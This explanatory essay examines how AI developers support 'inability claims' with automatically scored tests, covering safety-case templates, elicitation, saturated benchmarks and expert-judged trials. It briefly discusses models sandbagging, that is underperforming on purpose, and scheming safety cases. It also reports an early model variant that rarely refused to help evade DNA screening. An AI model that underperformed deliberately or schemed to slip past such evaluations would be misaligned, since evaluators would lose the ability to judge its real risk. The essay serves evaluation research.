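# Gradability bias in AI inability claims: what failure on automatically scored tasks shows about dangerous capabilities

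## What is an inability claim, and what do precursor tasks do in it?

An inability claim is the claim that an AI system cannot do some dangerous thing, even with all safeguards removed. A developer who makes one is claiming that the system is too weak to be dangerous, not that it is well behaved or well guarded. Developers usually support the claim by testing the system on a collection of tasks. If the system fails most of them, the developer concludes that it could not, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack or help a person make a biological weapon. Many of the tasks are short, and a computer can score them.

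OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o is a simple case. The *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, reports the model's results on 172 capture-the-flag challenges. These are hacking-competition puzzles in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program, website or encryption scheme to find a hidden string of text, the flag. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk "Low" because it judged that GPT-4o did not advance the real-world exploitation of software flaws enough to count as a medium risk.

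The verdict is hard to fault for a model that weak, but it was about real-world exploitation, which the puzzles did not contain. The puzzle designers built their targets to be broken into, whereas real-world exploitation includes attacks on the computers that run power grids and water supplies. Concluding from the failed puzzles that GPT-4o would be of little use against a power grid requires a further premise, that a model that cannot solve the puzzles cannot carry out the attack or usefully help with it.

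The leading developers have published frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. An inability claim releases a developer from these commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm of that industry body has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High in cybersecurity needs protections against misuse before outside release. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI made a typical inability claim in April 2025, when its Safety Advisory Group determined that the models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in AI self-improvement.

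Developers also give up such claims. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High cyber capability but short of Critical. This is also an inability claim, about the level above High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

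### The argument step by step

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) wrote out reasoning that usually stays implicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear operators and railways have long had to produce them. Clymer and colleagues considered what a safety case for AI would look like and sorted the possible arguments by what prevents the harm. The system may be unable to cause it. If it is able, outside controls may stop it, the system may be trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. They compare the problem to explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond, with the inability argument being that the robber is an infant.

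Their standard inability argument has six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to work out how a system could do harm, has identified strategies by which users or the system could cause an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the system at all.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do the tasks is unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
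4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at them.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the system, that it has not missed an easier one.

A test score is direct evidence for only one of these steps, that the system fails the tasks. Developers have to argue for the rest by other means. The step that connects the tasks to the strategies matters most, because if it is false, the system can fail every test without deliberately underperforming and still be dangerous.

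A proxy task is any feasible test task that stands in for the whole capability, which is the dangerous ability that the claim is about. Testers need proxy tasks because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, it would be dangerous to test directly whether a system can develop a bioweapon. In their examples, the proxy task for a chatbot that gives terrorists a weapon recipe is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a system that copies itself across the internet and earns money to support itself, the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For a system that breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal another model, it is to spot login flaws when given a list of relevant information.

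Each of these is a precursor task, a proxy task that tests a single ability thought to be needed for the whole capability. If the capability really needs that ability, failing the task should be strong evidence that a system lacks the capability. A pass proves little, since a system that can open a Mechanical Turk account is still far from earning a living with it. The weak point in the argument is that somebody has to judge whether the capability is possible without the missing ability, which can't be determined from the score.

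Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument as strong where it applies and usable without new research, but they rated its scalability as weak. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

### A template for cyberattack

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) turned the general argument into a template that a developer could fill in for one danger. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They break the broad claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims, until each is small enough for evidence to support it.

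The breakdown starts with a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the worked example the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The harm is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure. On this account, a developer need only test the easiest combinations of attacker and target that would still do unacceptable harm, because a system that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

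The claim in the example is that the AI system gives this attacker no significant uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, and Goemans and colleagues measure it by skill level. For the claim to hold, the system must not raise the data analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

To test this, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template has two collections of capture-the-flag challenges, one on discovering flaws and one on exploiting them. A discovery task might be to identify which file in a program contains a flaw, and then which lines. The developer then sets a threshold score for each collection that separates a non-expert's performance from an apprentice's. The best way to set it is to have people of both kinds attempt the tasks using only internet search, although volunteers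 may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. The developer then runs the evaluation, with the system working alone, with hints from a person, or as an assistant to human participants. If the scores stay below the thresholds and the evaluation was sound, the developer concludes that this risk model gives no cause for concern and moves to the next. The procedure does not cover wholly new kinds of attack, for which the template relies on monitoring after release.

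This chain depends on a condition that Goemans and colleagues state openly. The proxy tasks are adequate if a failure to score above the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. Clymer and colleagues put the same link in their second step. It is a demanding condition, and other parts of the template set weaker ones. When the template introduces proxy tasks, it requires only that performance on them correlate with the high-level capability, and when it discusses evidence, it requires the tasks to be "strong indicators" of real help to an attacker. A correlation can hold even when failing the tasks doesn't show that the capability is missing. Marks in a driving theory test surely correlate with driving skill, yet plenty of good drivers would fail the test if they sat it tomorrow. Goemans and colleagues list ways in which the condition could fail. Commercial pressure may tempt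 evaluators to pick tasks that the system does badly on, and scores on separate tasks may not capture the full ability, because skills interact.

Goemans and colleagues give two reasons for using capture-the-flag challenges: designers can adapt them to many skills and levels of difficulty, and they are "easily gradable". A program can score an attempt instantly because the player either has the flag or does not. This saves time and cost, but the adequacy condition concerns only whether the tasks are relevant. A puzzle can be easy to grade and have no bearing on whether a data analyst could get into a power station. Gradability bias is the tendency to choose test tasks because a program can score them, and the error this brings into conclusions. The template does not commit a developer to that error, but it shows how convenience can influence the choice of tasks when only relevance should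 count.

Company rules can make convenient tests more influential. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model. If the scores stay below preset thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, OpenAI conducts slower "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts and laboratory studies. The group must also weigh everything else it knows, so low scores don't guarantee a pass, but the rule allows an inability claim to rest on computer-scored proxies alone. The rule may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

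### Why a failing score needs elicitation behind it

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. Testers hardly need it to show that a system can do something, since one demonstration is enough. But a claim that the system cannot do something covers every way someone might use it, including ways the testers did not try. An attacker may write better prompts than the testers did, or give the model better software.

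Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a score may fall short of a system's ability. The testers may not have applied enough effort or skill, or the system may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In 2024 they regarded sandbagging as hypothetical. To address the first problem, they recommend repeatedly improving the prompts, the fine-tuning and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages) until more effort brings little gain. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. A data analyst with $1,000 will not do much retraining, while a state might do a lot, using private data that the testers do not have.

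Clymer and colleagues considered fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available check, but warned that a model may be able to do a task in a way the demonstrations never show. For reasons like this, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world. But an inability claim asserts an upper bound, and the developer always has to cover the gap between the two with a safety margin or judgement.

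It is often hard to tell how much elicitation went into a published score. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that it had tried a variety of methods, "including custom training where relevant", but did not specify where that was. A critic complained at the time, in a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, of finding no mention of fine-tuning in the evaluation sections. A year later OpenAI was more forthcoming about gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave it extra training to estimate the most a well-equipped attacker could get out of it. In cybersecurity the training made little difference. This result supports an inability claim much better than a failing score from the unmodified model would, though they acknowledged that richer scaffolding or more varied training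 data might have done more.

When elicitation falls short, a system can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. This is a false fail. The opposite error is a false pass, in which a system passes without having the ability. OpenAI found false passes when it tested whether GPT-4o could act on its own online. In a few runs the model satisfied the automatic grader, but staff who examined the runs by hand found that it had not done the task. In one, it had started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. A false fail is the more serious error for an inability claim, because it makes a dangerous system look harmless.

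Tests also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had stopped reporting results on high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges because they had become too easy to be informative. Only a year before, GPT-4o had solved 19% of OpenAI's high-school challenges. Scores on harder material rose just as fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives OpenAI's own capture-the-flag figures as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Testers respond by writing harder tasks, but this weakens the argument, because the harder a task is compared with the attack it stands for, the less a failure on it reveals.

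### Scoring and coverage are separate matters

A program can score the result of a gradable task against a fixed answer, test or number, while a qualified person must assess the result of a judged task. An end-to-end task covers the whole chain of steps, and a precursor task covers one of them. Both end-to-end and precursor tasks can be gradable or judged. People often confuse the two distinctions because the familiar tests are either gradable and partial, like a capture-the-flag puzzle, or judged and end-to-end, like a long laboratory trial assessed by experts.

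| | Part of the chain (precursor task) | Whole chain (end-to-end task) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable: a program scores the result | A capture-the-flag challenge: find the flaw in one program and recover the flag | A simulated network attack: work through a series of machines to a fixed objective |
| Judged: a qualified person assesses the result | A biologist reads the model's advice on one failed laboratory step | Novices attempt a full laboratory procedure with AI help, and specialists assess their work |

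A task can be open-ended in its route and still have a result that testers can check. Goemans and colleagues noted that testers can usually convert even complex, multi-step attacks on a practice network into capture-the-flag form, with the flag at the end of the chain. The UK's AI Security Institute runs both capture-the-flag challenges and multi-step attack simulations, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model showed improvement on both. The security firm Irregular has moved further from the puzzle format. Its FrontierCyber tests, described in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Nobody tells the model where to look, but testers can verify whether it met the objective.

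The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. A longer simulated attack, which a program can still score, will help if the trouble with the puzzles is that they are only parts of an attack. But some of what an attacker does may have no checkable answer, such as choosing a worthwhile target or talking an employee out of a password. A longer simulation may leave those things out, so somebody with experience has to assess them. An end-to-end task is also only a proxy for the whole capability. Wallace and colleagues ran their models on small simulated networks, where none reached the objective without hints, and took such failure as a strong indicator that key skills were missing. They added that the simulations were still simpler than a real company's systems.

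The capture-the-flag results on which OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cyber risk all belong in the upper left corner of the table. Evidence from that corner is enough only when failing the gradable parts supports a conclusion about the whole. This mattered little for GPT-4o, because the model was so far from dangerous that even a poor test would have placed it correctly. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as systems improve and their scores approach the threshold, because the outcome then starts to depend on uncertain judgments about how well the tests represent the real danger and where the threshold belongs.

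## Why do assessors test what a computer can score?

Developers favour tests that a program can score, though how strongly depends on the company and on how one counts. Ho and Berg (2025) examined biological-risk tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They reviewed the tests that eight AI companies had reported for their latest models as of June 2025, and called a test a benchmark if it set closed questions and a program marked the answers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

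Those percentages are based on only ten, four and five tests, so one test can change them a lot, and some tests could have been classified differently. Anthropic's ten, for Claude Opus 4, included four benchmarks, three uplift trials or red-teaming exercises, two tests that people marked by hand, and one whose format was unclear. Ho and Berg counted four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology research, as one test. Counting them separately would give seven out of thirteen, or 54%. A program also marked one of OpenAI's two open-ended tests, so the share of its tests that a program can score is three out of four, not 50%. Across the three companies, a program marked at least 11 of the 19 tests.

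The count also gives every test equal weight, however much it influenced the company's decision, and it covers only what companies chose to publish. Meta mentioned tests for its Llama 4 models but did not describe the tests. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released nothing about whether they had run any tests.

### What the system cards of late 2026 contain

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are versions of one model and differ only in their safeguards. The card's dangerous-capability tests divide as follows.

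| Danger | A program scores the result | People assess the result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Long virology design tasks; the Virology Capabilities Test; getting DNA orders past screening; designing RNA sequences; predicting which virus shells will assemble | Red teaming by experts and non-experts; a planning exercise for teams of biologists |
| Cyberattack | ExploitBench; OSS-Fuzz; Firefox 147; ExploitGym | None |
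| Automated AI research | CoBench | No set task, only staff experience from daily use |

In total, programs score ten of the tests and people score two. Two of the ten are borderline. In CoBench, the model has to diagnose faults that Anthropic's engineers once solved, and another model grades the diagnosis against the cause the engineers found. In ExploitGym, the model has to produce a working attack that captures a secret flag, and the same model then judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. The count excludes tests by outside organisations and an index that combines many benchmark scores.

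The two tests judged by experts were substantial. In the red teaming, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated its help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the result from 0 to 3. In the planning exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent specialists graded the plans. Anthropic had also run a virology uplift trial in April for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in that model's card, participants using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an older model.

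Judged evidence also carried more weight than its share of the tests suggests. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. The program-scored tests did little to support that claim, since the model did as well as leading human candidates at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic called such tests necessary but not sufficient and relied on the red teams' reports, chiefly that the model had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated task suites for AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It gives most weight to its own staff's experience of working with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, complained in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the assessments in these two areas had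 drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". The cybersecurity assessments have not changed in this way, and all four of their capability tests have fixed technical results, from crashing a program to taking full control of it.

OpenAI's recent system cards also lean toward computer-scored tests in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a model aimed at life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical tests. They include a multi-select virology quiz and two exercises in predicting how proteins behave, and none of the eight is named as a red-teaming exercise or a trial with human participants. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments".

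Some of the newer tests are very different from quizzes. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three that he had not seen before. One, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis, and the estimate is scored against the actual result. Another, EUREKA-Bench, attempts to measure scientific creativity. The model invents a method for a prediction problem, such as how stable a protein will be, and is graded on how well the method predicts results the model has not seen and, separately, on novelty. OpenAI was interested in open-ended creativity, and it tested this by finding a task with a verifiable result. The third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

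### Three weeks to test a model

Assessors use tests that a computer can score partly because they have little time before a model is released. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, helped run a trial in the summer of 2025 that gave some novices AI help with laboratory work and others only the internet. The trial lasted eight weeks, and developers launched four new frontier models in that time. Righetti writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of this kind cannot fit into an ordinary release.

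The dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) support this. The biosecurity group received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its first findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. An eight-week trial starting on the first day of access would have run until 21 December.

METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess the model's AI research ability. It ran a few tests of its own, but told Anthropic that it had relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models. When outside assessors have only two weeks, much of the evidence available to them is the developer's existing scores.

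Developers also limit how often they run the slow tests. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published only three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, argues that the new model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has not improved on several of the weaknesses that ruled out the earlier model as a substitute for weapons specialists. Anthropic thus reuses experts' verdict on one model for the next, with help from tests that can show how similar the two models are.

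A three-week window explains why testers choose tests that a program can score, but the companies themselves choose the release dates that make the window so short.

### Tests that can be written down beforehand

A company that promises to add safeguards when a model reaches some level of ability needs a test that shows when the model has reached it. If the test depends on the opinion of a few employees, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its word. An example protocol for autonomous AI, drawn up in 2024, was therefore meant to be something that a developer could specify in advance and score mostly objectively, that relied as little as possible on the judgement of a small group, and that an external evaluator could check. One worry behind this was that a company whose model had crossed a threshold would face pressure to design new tests that gave a more convenient answer.

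The same worry led the assessors to rate tasks by how long each takes a person, which is fairly easy to measure objectively. They also averaged a model's results over repeated runs, partly because if a single success or failure decided the outcome, someone could rerun the test until they got the result they wanted. But they did not require automatic scoring. If no program could score a run, a person would score it using written guidelines. Someone would also read the records of failed runs to check whether the test software was at fault. The tasks ranged from those that take a person a minute to those that take more than a hundred hours, such as writing a worm that takes over a network. Only one or two tasks were in the two longest categories.

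Companies have made limited use of published thresholds to commit themselves. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear threshold for any individual biology test. Anthropic does publish them. Its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, is 0.221, the average score of expert virologists. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On the RNA design task, the first threshold is the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and the model passed that too. Anthropic had said beforehand that a pass on this task would be an early indicator and insufficient by itself, so it broke no promise by later concluding that the model lacked the ability in question. But a published threshold does little to restrain a company that remains free to reach that conclusion after a model passes.

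### Comparing one model with another

Once someone has written a question set, anyone with access can give it to every new model, which saves the work of inventing a new test. According to Ho and Berg, benchmarks are the only biology tests whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies. Outsiders did not know, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, even though the two companies' models were about equally capable in general.

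These comparisons are less exact than scores with two decimal places make them look. When Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not think the differences matter for its conclusions, which seems right, but the reversal shows that such a test cannot reliably rank models whose scores are this close. People can also compare models, as the biologists who had red-teamed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did when they rated the newer model as equal or lower.

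The funder Open Philanthropy ranked these conveniences below relevance in its 2025 call for new tests of AI agents. It required tests to measure what they claim to measure, and it preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors. It gave Cybench, a widely used collection of capture-the-flag challenges, as an example of a test that captured only a precursor. It listed finely graded scoring and compatibility with common testing software separately, as nice to have.

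### Few experts, and dangerous material

Tests scored by people need experts, who are hard to find. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), outside reviewers agreed that the model probably could not replace weapons specialists, but they were uneasy that this conclusion depended so heavily on subjective ratings from what may have been fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, which on Anthropic's scale means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few raters, replacing one could change the overall result. A computer program applies the same rule to every answer, although the rule may be a poor one.

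Writing an answer key still requires experts. Virologists had to write and review the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, and Ho and Berg note that some are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement. The key settles the disagreement once, before any model takes the test. A key is much harder to write for research that nobody has done before. Righetti expects trials of whether AI helps expert teams to be harder than his own for this reason, and because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices.

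Secrecy also affects the choice of tests. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack might itself help an attacker, whereas a score reveals little. Testers can also replace the dangerous subject with a harmless one. The virus shells in Anthropic's prediction task are of a type that does not cause disease and is used in gene therapy, and Sequitur's simulated workflow used three benign organisms. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some methods of cyberattack secret, so a developer without official help may not know what to test for.

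None of this requires automatic scoring. A company could publish an expert panel's average rating and keep the transcripts private, as Anthropic largely does. Secrecy does make judged tests harder to trust, because outsiders see the rating but not what the experts rated. It can also become an excuse for withholding more than necessary. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had described a bioweapons planning trial for Claude Opus 4 without giving the range of possible scores, and they doubted that this detail could help anyone build a weapon.

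### Is it the money?

Cost is an obvious explanation, but Righetti's figures complicate it. Goemans and colleagues call human uplift experiments expensive, and Ho and Berg thought it little surprise, given the costs, that companies had not included trials with real laboratory work. Righetti's trial cost $1.9 million. By his figures, that is about a third less than one leading question set, LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and nearly five times as much as another, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million).

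Three numbers, one of them an estimate, are weak evidence, and Righetti has an interest in the matter, since his article is partly an appeal for people to join the organisation that ran the trial with him. The comparison also covers only the price of creating a test, and automatic scoring saves more when the test is reused. In the RNA design task, each attempt was allowed one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which the outside reviewers price at $50. Anthropic's eight attempts would thus have used at most about $400 worth of tokens. To repeat the laboratory trial with a new model, somebody has to find new novices and supervise them for another eight weeks.

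Righetti replies that benchmarks were reassuring because models did worse than experts on them, but models now overtake the experts within months. Replacing a question set that often makes it expensive per year of use. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to include a second model in a trial already under way. This narrows the cost gap between trials and benchmarks for a company that tests several models together, but not for one that wants a result on each model before release.

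Under the 2024 protocol, an evaluation should take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. Ten a year at that price would cost $20 million, and according to the protocol, only a much higher bill might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. Righetti's trial would have met the cost limit but exceeded the time limit by about a month, even before counting the preparation.

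Righetti finds that the real obstacle is preparation. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 participants, and then someone had to read through hundreds of pages to find where the AI had given bad advice. He concludes that the shortage is of skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, and that pooled contributions from companies or government institutes could cover the cost. If he is right, the big developers could afford far more judged testing than they do, but they could not arrange it in the month before a launch.

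### The incentive to choose tasks a model fails

The reasons so far would apply even to a tester with no stake in the result, but developers have a stake in it. A finding that a model is dangerous brings extra safeguards and perhaps a delay, and Ho and Berg note that this gives companies a motive to test too little or to report less than they find. Goemans and colleagues warn of the temptation to pick tasks that the system does badly on. This is harder to spot, because every score in the resulting safety case would be accurate. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the selection or following an external standard for tasks.

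This is a different problem from gradability bias, although the two can produce the same list of tests. They would have been hard to tell apart with GPT-4o, because it mostly failed the capture-the-flag challenges, which were also convenient to score. In 2026 the two lead to different tests. METR told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, like other current models, is especially strong where success has a clear measure and feedback is plentiful. It did strikingly well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but fell short of experts on the two tests that called for the most judgement, one of which involved doing open-ended research and writing a report. A company that wanted a failing score from a model like this would be better off choosing a judged task.

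Anthropic's claims about new weapons and AI research now rest mainly on judged evidence. The shift alone does not show that Anthropic chose this evidence because the model still fails on it, since any honest inability claim has to rest on failures, and a saturated test no longer produces any. Anthropic also intends to drop a test that Mythos 5.1 did badly on, which a company collecting failures would want to keep. In that test, the model has to design DNA fragments that will get past the screening of orders, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses and other pathogens. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the test is that the scores may not indicate whether the designs would work.

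Letting outsiders choose the tasks would be better protection than inferring motives, but this happens only in some cases. METR chose some of its own tests of AI research ability for Mythos 5.1. For biological and chemical weapons, the outside reviewers found no sign that any third party had independently assessed the model before release, which they called highly concerning. Ho and Berg suggest that independent assessment may not happen unprompted because a company can more easily run the tests itself.

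### When the preference is reasonable

A tester with little time has good reason to begin with tests that a program can score. Ho and Berg, who are sceptical of benchmarks, accept that a poor result on the existing biology sets is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they find high scores ambiguous. If they are right, testers can use the quick tests as a filter and reserve the experts' time for the models that get through. Open Philanthropy wanted research into this arrangement, in which testers would use results from cheap evaluations to decide when to run expensive ones.

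Faster testing can matter for safety as well as for the release date. SecureBio's tests showed that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. SecureBio reported this, and before the public release OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A better study that finished after the release would have been too late to prompt that fix. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complained about subjective evidence, but they still asked for more experts, along with new automated tests aimed at the steps that hold an attacker back, because they expect the time available for testing before release to shrink.

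Righetti proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on every model, with a serious trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean in practice. His condition is that the company must be able to reverse its decision. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that people reach only through the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The company cannot tighten them once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

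The arrangement also needs quick tests that some models still fail, because a test that every new model passes does not help testers decide which models the experts should examine. In biology, such tests were running out by 2025. Righetti observes that many benchmarks saturated that year and could no longer clearly rule out risk.

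## When does failing the parts show inability at the whole?

An inability claim based on precursor tasks has two premises, that the whole capability requires some ability P and that the system cannot do P. If both are true, the system lacks the whole capability. For example, someone who cannot swim will not finish a triathlon, and we can conclude this without testing their cycling. Because the argument is valid, anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt either that the whole requires P or that the system cannot do P.

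*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about AI that manipulates people, distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments. In a direct argument, testers have the model attempt a safe imitation of the dangerous act, such as manipulating volunteers, and find that it fails. In an indirect argument, they show that the model lacks some skill and assume that the dangerous act requires it. According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), the assumption has to be that nobody can succeed at the dangerous task without being able to succeed at the proxy task that tests the skill (the necessity condition). Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, think evaluators could sometimes justify this condition for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand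 the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might reach its goal by an inhuman method that doesn't require the skill.

Some proposed standards for proxies are much weaker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that researchers check how well a harmless proxy predicts results on similar tasks before applying its results to less similar ones. Its example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in those results. A proxy could pass that mark and be useful for comparing many systems, even if a system could fail the proxy and still succeed at the real task.

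### Required parts and alternative parts

To judge whether a part is necessary, assessors need some idea of how the parts fit together. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe a way to map this in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, where scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Evaluators first draw a graph in which each node is a capability and each arrow is a dependency or influence between two capabilities. They then devise and run tasks for the nodes, convert each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability for the dangerous capability at the top. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators usually leave out the drawing and the explicit probabilities.

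The arrows in such a graph do not show whether a part is required or is only one of several alternatives, and an inability argument depends on that difference. In this simplified graph for stealing a company's data, every row is required, and the entries within a row are alternatives.

| Stage of the theft (every stage is required) | Ways to get through it (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | Exploit a software flaw; trick an employee out of a password; buy a stolen password |
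| Reach the machine that holds the data | Exploit another flaw; reuse passwords found on the way |
| Get the data out | Upload it to an ordinary web service; have an employee carry it out |

If the system cannot get through one row, it cannot steal the data, however well it does on the others. But to show that it cannot get through the first row, testers must show that it fails at all three methods, and there must be no fourth. A capture-the-flag challenge tests only the software flaw, so it cannot show whether a criminal using the system could buy a password instead.

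The rule for combining scores also differs between rows and entries. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of success with each of the three ways in, and the chances are independent. It looks weak on every test, but the chance that at least one way works is 49%, because all three fail 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. An assessor who averaged the scores would report 20%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, warns more generally that a system with several middling abilities may be effective once somebody combines them in a suitable workflow.

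Balesni and colleagues require the graph to contain every relevant capability, but they say no agreed procedure can establish that it does. If the evaluators overlook a required stage, the real theft is harder than they think, so the inability claim is safer than it looks. Overlooking an alternative way to carry out the theft is more serious, because the claim may then be false even though every test result behind it is correct.

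### Four ways for the inference to break

**Failing at a part doesn't show inability at the whole if the whole can be done without that part.** In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in. The model did badly on tests of both, and lacking either would be enough to rule out such harm. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for flaws in this argument. They found two disasters that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows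 computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed defective code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to a sensitive system and a lapse in ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage.

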